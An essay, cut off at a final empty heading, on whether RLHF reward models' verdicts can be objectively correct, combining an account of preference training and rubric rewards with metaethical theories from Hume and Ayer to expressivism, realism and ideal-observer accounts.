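# Whether a reward model's verdicts can be objectively correct

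## What a reward model produces and what "correct" might mean

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and an output, usually text from a language model, and returns a score or verdict on the output. Developers train most reward models on comparisons, which are recorded choices between two outputs for the same prompt. The judge who chooses may be a paid annotator, an expert, a user or another model. Developers then use the reward model's scores to train a language model to produce more outputs that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known through ChatGPT.

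When a reward model scores one answer higher than another, the higher score looks like a statement that the first answer is better. Whether that statement can be correct, and in what sense, depends partly on where the score comes from.

### From comparisons to a score

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes RLHF in four steps. People rank outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. The developers then combine the rankings where several people have judged the same output, fit a reward model to the result, and use that model to adjust the language model.

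InstructGPT, which OpenAI built in 2022, is a well-documented early case. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reports that OpenAI used a screening test to hire 40 contractors and collected about 33,000 prompts for the reward model, some from customers and some from the contractors. The contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026). A ranking of four outputs contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36.

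Judges often record how strongly they prefer one output to the other. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. Developers commonly discard these grades before training and keep only which output won, so the training data doesn't distinguish a slight preference for A from a strong one. Both outputs may also be wrong, since the judge only has to prefer one to the other.

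To build the reward model itself, developers usually take an existing language model and add a small layer that outputs a single number. They then need a rule that connects these numbers to the judges' choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that each output has a hidden positive strength, and that the chance of A winning is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each strength is written as e^r, where r is the score, and top and bottom are divided by e^(r_A), the rule becomes:

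P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose answer A scores 1.2 and answer B scores 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a judge chooses A is 1/(1 + e^−0.8), or about 0.69. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. A score of 1.2 has no meaning on its own because the formula uses only the difference.

For each comparison, the training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the judge's choice. In the case above, the penalty is 0.37 if the judge chose A and 1.17 if the judge chose B. The training program adjusts the model's parameters over many thousands of comparisons to make the average penalty small.

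The formula has no term for quality or truth. Lambert notes that some researchers have applied it to pairs of solutions to a problem, one correct and one incorrect. The architecture and the penalty stay the same, but the score now relates to correctness rather than to anyone's preferences. The mathematics therefore doesn't determine what a score is about. If anything does, it is the data and the instructions to the judges.

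In the last stage, OpenAI took a further 31,000 prompts without human labels, had the language model answer them, scored the answers with the reward model, and used a reinforcement learning algorithm to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because the score is at best an approximation of what they want. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, also covers uses that leave the language model unchanged, such as generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. In all these uses, the score replaces human judgment on outputs that no human has compared.

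Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. Coyne argues that almost all the questions about what the judges are doing also apply to these methods.

### The forms now in use

The single learned score is the oldest form, and *Open Rubric System* (2026) still calls it the standard one in RLHF. The paper also states the common complaint that the score reduces varied preferences to one number. A developer can see that A got 1.2 and B got 0.4, but the model gives no reason.

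A generative reward model writes out an assessment before it gives a verdict. *CDRRM* (2026) reports that research has moved toward these models largely because single scores are opaque. In the simplest version, a developer gives a general-purpose language model instructions, a question and two answers. Lambert reproduces a well-known set of instructions that tells the model to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, explain the comparison briefly, and then choose A, B or a tie. Readers can check the written reasons, but those reasons may not be what produced the verdict. Lambert adds that generative reward models have tended to score lower than the older kind on reward model benchmarks.

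The remaining form scores an output against a rubric, a set of weighted criteria. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, calculate the reward by multiplying the output's score on each criterion by that criterion's weight and adding up the results. For example, a rubric for a question about medicine might give 5 points for stating a safe dose, 3 for saying how often to give it and 2 for listing the signs that call for a doctor. An answer that does the first and the last gets 7 out of 10. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports the argument of rubric supporters that ordinary training teaches a model a ranking, whereas rubric training teaches it the basis for the ranking. Rubrics do make the basis for a score easier to see, but they do less to make the score correct, since somebody still had to decide that a safe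 dose is worth 5 points and the warning signs 2.

Developers also mix these forms. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a generative model trained to work through a rubric one criterion at a time, and Wu lists models that return both a number and a written critique.

### Three cases

Three comparisons show how differently the word "better" can behave.

A parent asks how much of a fever medicine to give a small child. One answer gives a safe and effective dose, and the other gives ten times as much. Coyne uses medication dosage as his example of a clearly objective matter.

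A user asks a language model for a joke to tell at a wedding, the model offers two, and the judge must pick the less offensive one. Coyne's closest example is whether it is offensive to reproduce offensive words from popular songs. He holds that no objective fact settles this and that developers should consult the community's standards.

In February 2025 Lambert asked the language models Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One poem was in neat rhyming couplets, and the other was in looser verse with a joke about the fish's three-second memory. He asks which is better and how anyone would tell, and contrasts this with a question about who is president, which has a clear right answer. In *Lecture 8*, he says more bluntly that developers use preferences when there is no right answer.

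Lambert assumes that last point about poems without arguing for it. Coyne likewise says of an assistant's tone that there is "no objectively correct answer, needless to say". Both may be right, but philosophers have defended the opposite view about art and about value in general. A developer who takes the assumption for granted has already answered much of this report's question.

### The terms

A *factual claim* is a claim about how things are. Claims about how much of a medicine is safe for a child of a certain weight are factual, and so are claims about which of two jokes most people in a country would find more offensive. An *evaluative claim* is a claim that something is good, bad, better or worse, in some respect or overall. A claim is *truth-apt* if it can be true or false. Factual claims are truth-apt, but there is dispute about whether evaluative claims are, because expressivists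 hold that evaluative sentences primarily express attitudes such as approval rather than describe facts.

A *criterion* is a stated feature or rule that someone uses to judge outputs. A verdict is *correct relative to criteria* if it is right according to named criteria, whether or not those are the right criteria to use. A verdict is *objectively correct* if it is right regardless of what criteria anyone holds.

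Lambert describes a prompt that asks for a poem about goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A short program can check which of two poems follows the rule, so a verdict by that criterion is correct or incorrect in the ordinary sense, whether or not anyone cares about the rule. Lambert also remarks in passing that the poem written without the rule was of lower quality, but he names no criterion for quality. People often talk about poems this way, as if such judgments could be correct, which fits poorly with the view that they can't be.

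Each case contains claims of all these sorts, and a single score can pass for any of them:

| Case | A factual claim about people | A claim relative to a criterion | An unqualified evaluative claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | Most parents would choose answer A | A states an amount within the official safe range | A is the better answer |
| Jokes | Most adults in the country would find joke A less offensive | A contains no slur, and B contains one | A is less offensive |
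| Poems | Most readers on a panel chose poem A | Every sentence of A starts with g | A is the better poem |

Whether a dose is safe is a fact about bodies and chemicals, but even here, calling the answer that states a safe dose *better* also relies on the standard that medical answers should be accurate and keep children from harm. The standard is easy to miss because hardly anyone rejects it.

Coyne separates standards that hold whatever anyone believes from standards constituted by a community's own beliefs or values. If offensiveness is of the second kind, a judge can still be wrong about the jokes, but the correct verdict would change if the community changed. A verdict could then be correct relative to that community's standard, but not objectively correct as defined above.

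"Objective" also has a weaker everyday meaning, "impartial". In the instructions for generative judges that Lambert reproduces, the line "Be as objective as possible" appears among instructions to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. A judge can do all of this and still apply a standard that only some people share.

### Predicting the judges, and the judges being right

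People who call a reward model accurate may mean that it predicts its judges well, or that its verdicts are right. Suppose the 0.69 worked out earlier concerns two answers about the dose, and that A gives the tenfold overdose but 69 judges in 100 choose it because it is tidy and confident. The score is then almost as good as possible as a forecast of what judges choose, but it is wrong as a verdict on which answer to give a parent. Further training on the same judges would only reinforce the forecast.

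Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model "to predict which model output our labelers would prefer". They say that the procedure aligns the language model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than with any broader notion of human values. Judges preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3 of the same size about 85 percent of the time, and contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had. These figures measure preference, so the researchers had to run other tests to find out whether the outputs had also become more truthful. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, for instance, InstructGPT models made things up 21 percent of the time, against 41 percent for GPT-3.

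Judges' scores can still differ from what is correct when models replace human judges. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, several leading models score each response against a rubric, and the reward model learns to match the median of their scores on each criterion. The median limits the effect of a single model's error, but the reward model still learns errors that most of the models share.

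The size of the gap depends on the case. The judges' answers about the dose can be checked independently and found wrong. For the jokes, judges from one country may report their own reactions faithfully and still misjudge what wedding guests in another country would find offensive. For the poems, it is unclear whether there is a gap at all. If a poem is better only because certain people prefer it, a model that correctly predicts their preferences has nothing further to get right. But if poems can be better or worse regardless of what people prefer, a whole panel of readers can be wrong about them.

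Someone who has to rule on a reward model's verdict therefore faces a series of decisions. Their order matters, since nobody can test a score before knowing what it is about:

1. What does the score claim? It may be a forecast of choices, a report on how an output fares by stated criteria, or a judgement that one output is better.
2. If it is a judgement that one output is better, could anything make that true independently of every standard?
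3. If the verdict is relative to criteria, which criteria, and what counts as applying them properly?
4. How far do criteria reach into matters of taste, such as poems and pictures?
5. Whose judgements set the target, and how should developers combine them when they conflict?
6. How much of that target can a single number express?
7. What test would show that the score tracks it?
8. When judges disagree, has one of them made a mistake?

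## Deciding what a score claims

Suppose a reward model returns 1.2 for answer A and 0.4 for answer B. These numbers become a claim only when someone takes them to represent something, just as a bare "39" could be a temperature, a speed or a place in a queue. The mathematics doesn't determine what the scores represent, so whoever relies on them has to choose.

### Four readings of "A scores above B"

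On the *forecast* reading, the score predicts that certain judges would choose A. The scores above predict that about 69 in 100 would. A single judge choosing B doesn't refute this, but the prediction would be false if such judges, shown many pairs with the same difference in score, chose the higher-scoring output only half the time. This reading matches the training, which penalises only poor predictions of the recorded choices, and it requires no view about value. But the forecast is incomplete until someone specifies which judges it covers, when they choose and under what instructions. Lambert points out that preferences drift during and after labelling, and that the score also reflects the judges' culture and the interface they used.

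On the *criteria* reading, a score means that A meets stated criteria better than B does. Lambert describes how developers can build training pairs for this: they sample one answer with a constraint, such as writing only in lowercase, and one without it, and label the one that follows the constraint as the winner. If a reward model trained on such pairs then scores an answer with capital letters higher, it has made a mistake. The advantage of this reading is that a critic can show where the verdict went wrong. But it only works if there are criteria. When judges simply chose what they liked, a developer who writes a rubric afterwards is guessing why they chose as they did.

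On the *plain verdict* reading, the score means that A is better. The score is false if A isn't better, and it is hard to say more about when it is false without taking a side on what makes one answer better than another. People use this reading because they usually want to know which answer is better. A parent who asks about a dose, for example, doesn't care which answer annotators would pick. Generative reward models also write out "A is better", so their output already has the form of a plain verdict. But training doesn't guarantee that the verdict is right, so anyone who relies on it needs an argument for why the judges' choices or the criteria show that A is better.

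Finally, the score may be only a *signal*, a quantity that an algorithm uses to adjust a language model. A signal cannot be false, but it can be bad for its purpose, as a thermostat setting can be too high without being untrue. Lambert describes a reward this way, as a number to maximise, and distinguishes it from a human preference, which is unstable and may not be a single number. This accurately describes a training run, in which nobody reads the scores. But a developer asked why they chose this signal will usually appeal to another reading of the score, for instance that it predicts what users choose. The signal reading also no longer applies once someone publishes the scores as a ranking of answers.

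Someone can accept several of these readings of the same score, but it is a mistake to defend one and then rely on another. For example, a developer might show that a reward model accurately predicts its judges' verdicts, then announce that it can identify better answers.

### From what judges choose to what is better

Hume made the best-known complaint about this kind of step in the eighteenth century. In *An Observation which may be found of some importance*, a paragraph of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he remarked that writers on morality reason about what is the case and then suddenly switch to what ought to be. Since "ought" expresses "some new relation or affirmation", he asked how it could follow from premises that contain nothing of the kind. Philosophy Now's *Hume on Is and Ought* gives a common interpretation, that no moral conclusion follows from premises without moral words.

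"Better" works like "ought" in this respect. The fact that 69 of 100 judges chose A doesn't imply that A is better. Adding the premise "whatever most judges choose is better" would make the inference valid, but that premise is itself evaluative, and no amount of data about choices establishes it. This division between claims about what is so and claims about what is good is called the fact–value distinction. It means that anyone who draws an evaluative conclusion needs an evaluative premise, but it leaves open what such a premise is and whether there are truths about value.

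Ayer held in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936) that a sentence makes a claim about the world only if experience can in principle verify it, and that value judgements fail this test. On his view, someone who says "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states only the fact that you stole the money. "Wrongly" expresses disapproval, as a tone of horror would, and adds no information. This view, called emotivism, is a form of non-cognitivism, the family of theories on which evaluative sentences don't state facts and so aren't true or false in any substantial sense. Cognitivists hold that such sentences are truth-apt, meaning they can be true or false.

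Ayer denied that "A is better" means "I approve of A" or "most people approve of A", which are both factual claims about psychology. He pointed out that a person can say, without self-contradiction, that something most people approve of isn't good. The same test shows that two of the readings above, the forecast and the plain verdict, are different claims, because a person can also say "Most judges would choose A, but A is worse" without self-contradiction.

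Ayer's main argument for emotivism depends on his rule about verification, so a reader who rejects the rule can reject the argument too. His account of how people argue depends less on that rule. He claimed that disputes about value are really disputes about facts or logic, and that they stop when the parties agree on the facts but still have different values. If two people both condemn a certain type of action, whether a given action belongs to that type is "a plain question of fact". Similarly, two judges with the same rubric can settle whether A states a safe dose. On Ayer's view, they cannot settle in the same way whether the rubric is the right one.

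A year later, Stevenson, in *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), started from the question that judges answer, whether one alternative is better than another. He set three conditions for an account of "good". People must be able to disagree about what is good, someone who recognises a thing as good must become more inclined to favour it, and scientific method alone must not be able to settle the matter. Defining "good" as "approved by most people" fails the second condition, because a person can see that the majority approves of something without being drawn to it. It also fails the third, because a vote could then prove an ethical judgement. Stevenson replied that an aristocrat would deny that the majority's approval was relevant, and that the definition was "democratic propaganda" in disguise. A developer who defines the better answer as the one most annotators choose is using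 the same kind of definition.

Stevenson proposed that ethical words mainly serve to influence people. His example is an arms manufacturer who declares that war is good. If the man only meant that most people approved of war, he would back down when shown that they didn't. Instead he might insist more strongly, because there would be more minds to change. Two people can differ in this way without disagreeing about any fact. The encyclopedia article *Emotive Theory of Ethics* calls this a "disagreement in attitude", as when one person opposes stealing and another doesn't.

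The signal reading is not a form of emotivism, although on both views the score does not state a fact. Stevenson was describing how words influence people's attitudes. A reward model's score does influence the language model in training, but it does so by changing parameters through arithmetic, and it would do so even if nobody had any attitude to the outputs.

### Whose attitude the score could express

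Later expressivists made the emotivists' idea more systematic. Schroeder explains in *What is the Frege-Geach Problem?* (2008) that they give the meaning of a sentence by saying what it is to think it. To think that grass is green is to have an ordinary belief, but to think that stealing is wrong is to be in some other state, such as disapproval. On this approach, "A is better than B" would express something like a preference for A.

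A reward model doesn't seem to have preferences of its own, since it can learn to predict other people's choices without liking or approving of anything. An expressivist who treats its score as an expression of attitude must therefore attribute that attitude to someone else.

The judges are the most obvious people whose attitudes a score could express, but they disagree. If 69 prefer A and 31 prefer B, a score difference of 0.8 doesn't match any judge's state of mind. It is more like a poll result, which describes attitudes without expressing any. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embedding Problem Response Strategies* (2023) notes that a person who says that Sarah thinks cursing is wrong reports Sarah's attitude and doesn't thereby condemn cursing. If the score only describes the judges' attitudes in this way, it is a forecast, and it is true or false in the ordinary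 sense.

The designers are more plausible in one respect. They select the judges, write the instructions and decide to use the result, so perhaps they endorse in advance whatever the model ranks higher. But if they learned that their model preferred the tenfold overdose, they would reject the verdict, and the score would then express an attitude they don't have. A user who looks at the scores and says "A is better" expresses a preference, but she expresses it through her own sentence rather than through the score.

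I think the expressivist should therefore say that a score at most reports attitudes, and that the verdict expresses an attitude only once a person adopts it.

 

Generative reward models seem harder to treat this way, because they print "A is better" in plain English. Expressivists can answer that, as Schroeder points out, people can say a sentence sarcastically or in jest without performing the act it is suited for, and a theory of meaning should concern what the sentence is suited to do. So "A is better" can keep its usual meaning when a model prints it, even if nobody has expressed anything by it.

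### "If A is better, publish A"

The main objection to expressivism concerns sentences in which nobody expresses the relevant attitude. Suppose that the publisher of a health leaflet reasons as follows:

1. If A is better than B, we should publish A.
2. A is better than B.
3. So we should publish A.

Anyone who accepts the two premises is committed to the conclusion, so "A is better than B" clearly means the same thing in both lines. Its meaning would change between them if it came from thewording's use to express a preference for A, because the publisher expresses that preference in line 2 but not in line 1, which she could accept before reading either answer.

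Peter Geach and John Searle independently raised this objection, now known as the Frege–Geach problem, in the 1960s. Geach also pointed out that "A is better" answers the question "Is A better?" and contradicts "A is not better", although neither the question nor the denial expresses a preference for A. Schroeder stresses that the difficulty is general. Evaluative words behave like "green" in every kind of complex sentence, including sentences about the past and about what someone hopes, so it is awkward to hold that they have a different kind of meaning.

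A program that keeps the higher-scoring output also follows a conditional, "if A's score exceeds B's, keep A." Its condition only compares numbers, so the Frege–Geach problem doesn't arise. The problem does arise when the publisher treats the score as support for line 2 and reasons from that line to a decision.

R. M. Hare's 1970 reply shaped later attempts. "This is not green" has different truth conditions from "this is green", yet "green" means the same in both, because "not" changes the truth conditions in a regular way. Hare proposed that evaluative sentences could work the same way, with "not" and "if" acting on what the simpler sentences are suited to do. Expressivists then have to say which attitude each complex sentence expresses and show that these attitudes produce the right logic.

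In 1984 Simon Blackburn proposed that a conditional expresses an attitude towards a combination of attitudes. By accepting line 1, the publisher disapproves of preferring A while not favouring its publication. If she then prefers A and still doesn't favour publishing it, she disapproves of her own combination of attitudes. Blackburn called this a "fractured sensibility" and used it to explain why the premises commit her to the conclusion.

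Mark van Roojen objected in 1996 that this makes too many arguments valid. If line 1 is replaced with "It is wrong to prefer A without favouring its publication", the new premise expresses the same attitude as the old one on Blackburn's account, so the argument should still be valid. But the new premise criticises a state of mind, and it doesn't follow that anyone should publish A. Schroeder considers the objection fatal to this type of account. The clash Blackburn describes resembles thinking that murder is wrong and committing murder anyway, which is a failing but not a logical contradiction.

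Allan Gibbard's approach is closer to ordinary logic. He pairs each way the facts might be with each complete set of norms, and treats a judgement as ruling out some of the pairs. His later version uses plans in place of norms. In a small example adapted to the leaflet, either A gives the safe dose and B the overdose, or the reverse, and A is the tidier answer in both cases. There are three sets of norms. "Safety" ranks the safer answer higher and requires the publisher to publish the better one. "Tidiness" ranks the tidier answer higher and has the same publishing rule. "Silence" also ranks the tidier answer higher, but forbids publishing either.

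| Facts and norms | A is better | If A is better, we should publish A | We should publish A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safe, Safety | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A safe, Tidiness | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A safe, Silence | Yes | No | No |
| A overdose, Safety | No | Yes | No |
| A overdose, Tidiness | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A overdose, Silence | Yes | No | No |

The conclusion holds in all three rows where both premises hold, so the argument is valid. A person who accepts the premises has ruled out every combination in which she shouldn't publish A. The table also shows how a judgement can mix facts and norms, since "A is better" excludes only the row in which A is an overdose and safety is the deciding criterion.

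Two difficulties remain. The Stanford Encyclopedia observes that a realist, who thinks that there are facts about value, could use the same table to represent beliefs about those facts, so the logic works but doesn't show that the judgements are attitudes. The other difficulty is about negation. A person who has read both answers may think that A is not better, perhaps because they are equally good. This is different from preferring B, and also from merely having no preference for A, which is true of someone who hasn't read the answers. Expressivists need to say what attitude this person has. The encyclopedia reports James Dreier's suggestion that they might be able to if they can distinguish indifference from indecision. Two equal scores from a reward model don't make that distinction.

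### Calling a verdict true without realism

Blackburn's wider programme, quasi-realism, starts from attitudes and tries to recover the ordinary practice of treating evaluative claims as true, false and open to argument. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2012), most contemporary non-cognitivists pursue it.

Expressivists can adopt a minimal account of truth, on which "it is true that A is better" means no more than "A is better". If they can explain the second sentence, they can also explain the first. Dreier showed that they still face the harder task of explaining conditionals. He imagined people who greet Bob with "Hiyo, Bob!" and later say "Bob is hiyo" for the same purpose. They can call "Bob is hiyo" true and form the sentence "If Bob is hiyo, then there is a dingo about", but nobody knows what the conditional means. Blackburn accordingly speaks of having to "earn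 the right" to talk of truth.

Suppose that quasi-realists do earn it. A developer can then say that the model's verdict on the dose is true. She can even say that the overdose would be the worse answer if every judge preferred it, because she condemns the overdose in that imagined case too. This sounds like a claim of objective correctness, and in practice she may defend it as a realist would. But by calling the verdict true she endorses it without gaining any more evidence for it, so her reasons for trusting it must be reasons for thinking that A is better.

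### Lu on AI judgements

These theories were all modelled on human speakers. In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) argues that they may fit artificial speakers badly. Lu is concerned with future systems that have an ethics of their own, which he or she takes to require the ability to work out moral principles, intend to act on them, and revise them on reflection. Such a system might do all this without emotions or desires, in which case its moral judgements could not express the attitudes that emotivism and expressivism require. According to standard cognitivism, moral judgements can be true or false because they express beliefs, but the system might not have beliefs in the human sense either.

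Lu considers avoiding the problem by ignoring mental states and asking only whether the system's sentences are assertions or something closer to commands. But both camps use mental states to explain why a sentence counts as one or the other. Lu concludes that the theories need substantial revision before they can cover such a system, not that they are false.

A reward model doesn't meet Lu's conditions. It derives no principles and intends nothing, and Lu says that adjusting to outside feedback isn't moral reflection. On Lu's account, the ethics of present systems is "ultimately a reflection of the moral principles of its human creators", and the reward model is one way developers impose it. This argument is most convincing for a model that outputs a single number. Lu's reason for extending it to current language models is weaker, because it relies on their working by next-token prediction,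 while Lu elsewhere holds that capacities matter and the underlying process doesn't. So a generative reward model that writes its own criteria is a more debatable case.

The argument about expressivism carries over easily, since a reward model gives even less reason to look for an attitude behind the verdict. But the puzzle is smaller, because the score may report the attitudes of people involved with the model. The argument about cognitivism carries over only in a limited way. A printed dosage table has no beliefs, but it is still wrong if it lists a dangerous dose. The missing belief is a problem for a theory that explains truth-aptness through the speaker's mind, but people can still check the output's content.

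Lu also describes an "expressivist system" as one that learns to "predict and maximise approval scores". That fairly describes what developers do with a reward model, but predicting approval isn't the same as expressing it. People of any philosophical persuasion can judge whether a prediction of approval is true or false.

### The dose, the jokes and the poems

The readings differ most in the dose example. When most judges choose the tidy answer that recommends an overdose, its higher score is correct as a forecast of their choice but false as a report on whether the stated dose is within the official safe range. As a plain verdict, the score is also false for anyone who thinks medical answers should keep children from harm. As a signal, it is neither true nor false, but it would train a language model to give dangerous advice. A developer should use the criteria reading here, because the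 relevant criterion is easy to state and the judges' preference is a poor guide to whether an answer meets it.

For the jokes, much depends on what "offensive" means. Ayer noted that "wrong" can describe what a particular society finds repugnant, which is an ordinary sociological claim, or it can condemn an act. "Offensive" has the same two uses. The couple need a forecast of their guests' reactions to know which joke would upset fewer of them, but they can't use a forecast to decide whether a joke that everyone would laugh at is demeaning.

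The poems offer the least to check. A forecast that most of a panel would choose the rhyming poem can be right, and so can a report that every sentence begins with g. Ayer applied his theory to beauty as well as morals, so he would have denied that "A is the better poem" states any further fact. He thought a critic's job was to point out features of a work and get others to share a feeling about it. A score alone does neither, although a generative model's written assessment can at least point out the joke about the fish's memory. Someone who takes the score as a plain verdict, one on which the whole panel could be mistaken, needs to explain what the panel would be mistaken about.

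## Whether one answer can be better independently of any standard

Anyone who reads a score as the plain verdict that answer A is better must explain what could make that verdict true. Philosophers have proposed several explanations, mostly for moral judgements. "A is the better answer" often isn't a moral claim, but the same explanations apply because it is a claim about which answer deserves preference.

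### Facts about value, or none at all

Moral realists hold that there are moral facts and that moral claims are true when they get those facts right. As LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) explain in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, a realist thinks that "murder is wrong" is true or false regardless of social conventions or anyone's views. A realist about answers would say the same of "answer A is better than answer B".

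Realists disagree about what kind of facts make one answer better than another. Naturalists such as Peter Railton and Richard Boyd identify them with facts that science could in principle study, such as facts about what meets people's needs. Answer A might then be better than answer B because people who read A end up healthier and better informed. A reward model that ranks B higher makes a factual error, which a researcher could show by following up with the readers. Non-naturalists such as G. E. Moore would reply that someone could accept every result of that study and still sensibly ask whether health and information are what make an answer good. They take value to be a further property, which people can learn about only by reflection.

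J. L. Mackie agreed with the realists that moral judgements claim an objective authority, but in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) he argued that nothing has this authority, so the judgements are all false. This view is called the error theory. It differs from the view of Ayer, who thought moral judgements made no such claim. Most people now think of accusations of witchcraft in a similar way to Mackie's view of morality, since the accusers mean what they say but there are no witches. If the theory extends to answers, "A is better" and "B is better" are both false when "better" means better regardless of anyone's standard, so a reward model would be wrong whichever of these verdicts it gave. Mackie did not object to verdicts by an agreed standard, so his argument would not rule out scores against a rubric.

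### Truth that depends on people

Relativists think evaluative claims can be true, but only relative to a framework of norms. Gilbert Harman compared this with motion. A passenger is at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the platform, and there is no further fact about whether she is really moving. Similarly, joke A might be less offensive than joke B by one family's norms and more offensive by another's.

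A developer who scores answers against a rubric doesn't have to be a relativist, because she may think her rubric is the right one or that a better one exists. The relativist makes the stronger claim that once someone has said how jokes fare by each family's norms, there is no further question about which joke is better. This makes it hard to understand a reformer who says her own society's norms are wrong. Relativists usually answer that she is appealing to deeper norms her society also accepts, but that doesn't seem true of every reformer.

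Constructivists hold that truths about value are what people would arrive at by reasoning correctly from a practical point of view. Suppose a judge cares far more about children's safety than about neat formatting, but chooses a neatly formatted answer that recommends an overdose for a child because he didn't read the dose. His choice conflicts with what his own values imply, so a constructivist can call it a mistake without assuming that any values exist independently of what people value.

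How objective this makes value depends on the starting point. Christine Korsgaard argues that acting for reasons at all commits a person to valuing humanity, so some conclusions bind everyone and a verdict can be right whatever standards people happen to accept. Sharon Street thinks that nothing so substantial follows from merely being an agent, so a verdict is right only for people whose values lead to it. She accepts that a perfectly consistent Caligula, who values torturing people above everything else, would be making no mistake about his reasons.

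### Ideal observers and better-informed selves

Another group of theories defines value by the reactions of someone in a better position to judge. Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that a moral claim is about how any ideal observer would react. His observer knows all the non-moral facts, can vividly imagine them, has no personal interest or passion in the matter, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. The claim can be true even if no such person exists. Firth's conditions would exclude the judge who missed the number and one who picked an answer because it agreed with his politics.

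Richard Brandt objected that two observers could meet all of Firth's conditions and still react differently, because normal people differ in temperament and upbringing. Two perfectly informed and impartial observers might disagree about which wedding joke is worse, for example, so it wouldn't be true that every ideal observer would condemn joke A more. Firth could add conditions until the disagreement disappeared, but if he required the observer to have the correct sensibility, he would be using the notion he set out to explain.

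David Lewis's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989) replaced the ideal observer with ordinary people in better conditions. For Lewis, to value something is to want to desire it, and something is a value if we would be disposed to value it after imagining it as fully as possible. A reader who has only skimmed two poems hasn't met that condition. Lewis allowed that people might differ even under those conditions, in which case what counts as a value would depend on who "we" are. He also conceded that his account doesn't quite match what people expect of values, which is that nobody could fail to care about them.

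In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that what a person has reason to do is what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational, with all the relevant true beliefs, no false ones, and a coherent set of desires. He added that all fully rational people would want the same things in the same circumstances. If so, there are correct answers that don't depend on anyone's present standards; otherwise, there are no reasons of the kind Smith describes, and error theory is correct. Smith was hopeful that they would agree because moral argument has produced agreement before, but no one has been able to observe whether fully rational people do.

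These accounts give different diagnoses when a reward model goes wrong, and they assign different weight to the comparisons that trained it:

| Account | What the reward model's mistake consists in | What human comparisons are evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalist realism | It ranks higher the answer that does worse on the facts that make answers good | Which answer is better, if judges notice those facts |
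| Non-naturalist realism | It ranks higher the answer with less value | Which answer is better, if judges' intuitions are reliable |
| Error theory | Its verdict implies that one answer is objectively better, when neither is | The judges' attitudes only |
| Relativism | It misapplies the relevant group's norms or applies another group's | That group's norms, if the judges belong to it |
| Constructivism | It departs from what people's values imply when worked out consistently | The values from which the reasoning starts |
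| Ideal-observer and dispositional accounts | It departs from what people would prefer in ideal conditions | Those preferences, if the judges' conditions come close to ideal |

### What disagreement shows

Mackie's first argument against objective values starts from the great differences between societies' moral codes. He thought that people mostly come to approve of the way of life they already take part in. For example, they approve of monogamy because they live monogamously. If this explains their convictions, we don't need to suppose that they have perceived any facts about value, even dimly.

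Realists reply that many moral disputes come from disagreement about non-moral facts, or from applying a shared principle to different circumstances. Two judges who rank the answers about the dose differently, for example, may only disagree about how much medicine is toxic. But this doesn't explain every dispute. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. The description gives everyone the same facts. Yet *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports that in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 63.4 percent of the philosophers who answered favoured diverting the trolley, 13.3 percent were against, and the rest gave other answers.

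Realists can still say that hard questions divide people in every field. Historians disagree about the causes of wars, but they don't conclude that the wars had no causes. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) notes that AI developers have no list of correct values to train on, because even experts on ethics haven't agreed on one, but she denies that this proves there are no real values. Disagreement gives us more reason to doubt that we know which answer is better than to doubt that one of them is. If careful and informed judges divide evenly over two answers, a developer should hesitate to say that she knows which is better, and a reward model trained on their judgments gives her no reason to be more confident.

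The same survey shows that philosophers also disagree about whether there are moral facts. Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 of them, or 23 percent, completed it. The following shares accepted or leaned toward each view:

| Question | First view | Second view | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there moral truth of the realist kind? | Moral realism, 62.1% | Moral anti-realism, 26.1% | 11.8% |
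| Do moral judgements state beliefs? | Cognitivism, 69.3% | Non-cognitivism, 20.7% | 10.3% |
| What is the status of aesthetic value? | Objective, 43.5% | Subjective, 40.6% | 18.9% |

The aesthetic figures add up to more than 100 percent because respondents could endorse more than one view. If we count only respondents who chose a single view, the shares are 40.2 and 37.2 percent. For comparison, 72.4 percent favoured realism about science.

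So a developer who treats it as obvious that moral verdicts can't be objectively correct disagrees with most of the philosophers who answered the survey. More of them would agree if she made the claim only about poems, but they were almost evenly split about that. These figures don't settle either question, because the respondents chose to take part and work mainly in English-language philosophy, and Bourget and Chalmers say it is unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth.

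### The oddness of objective values

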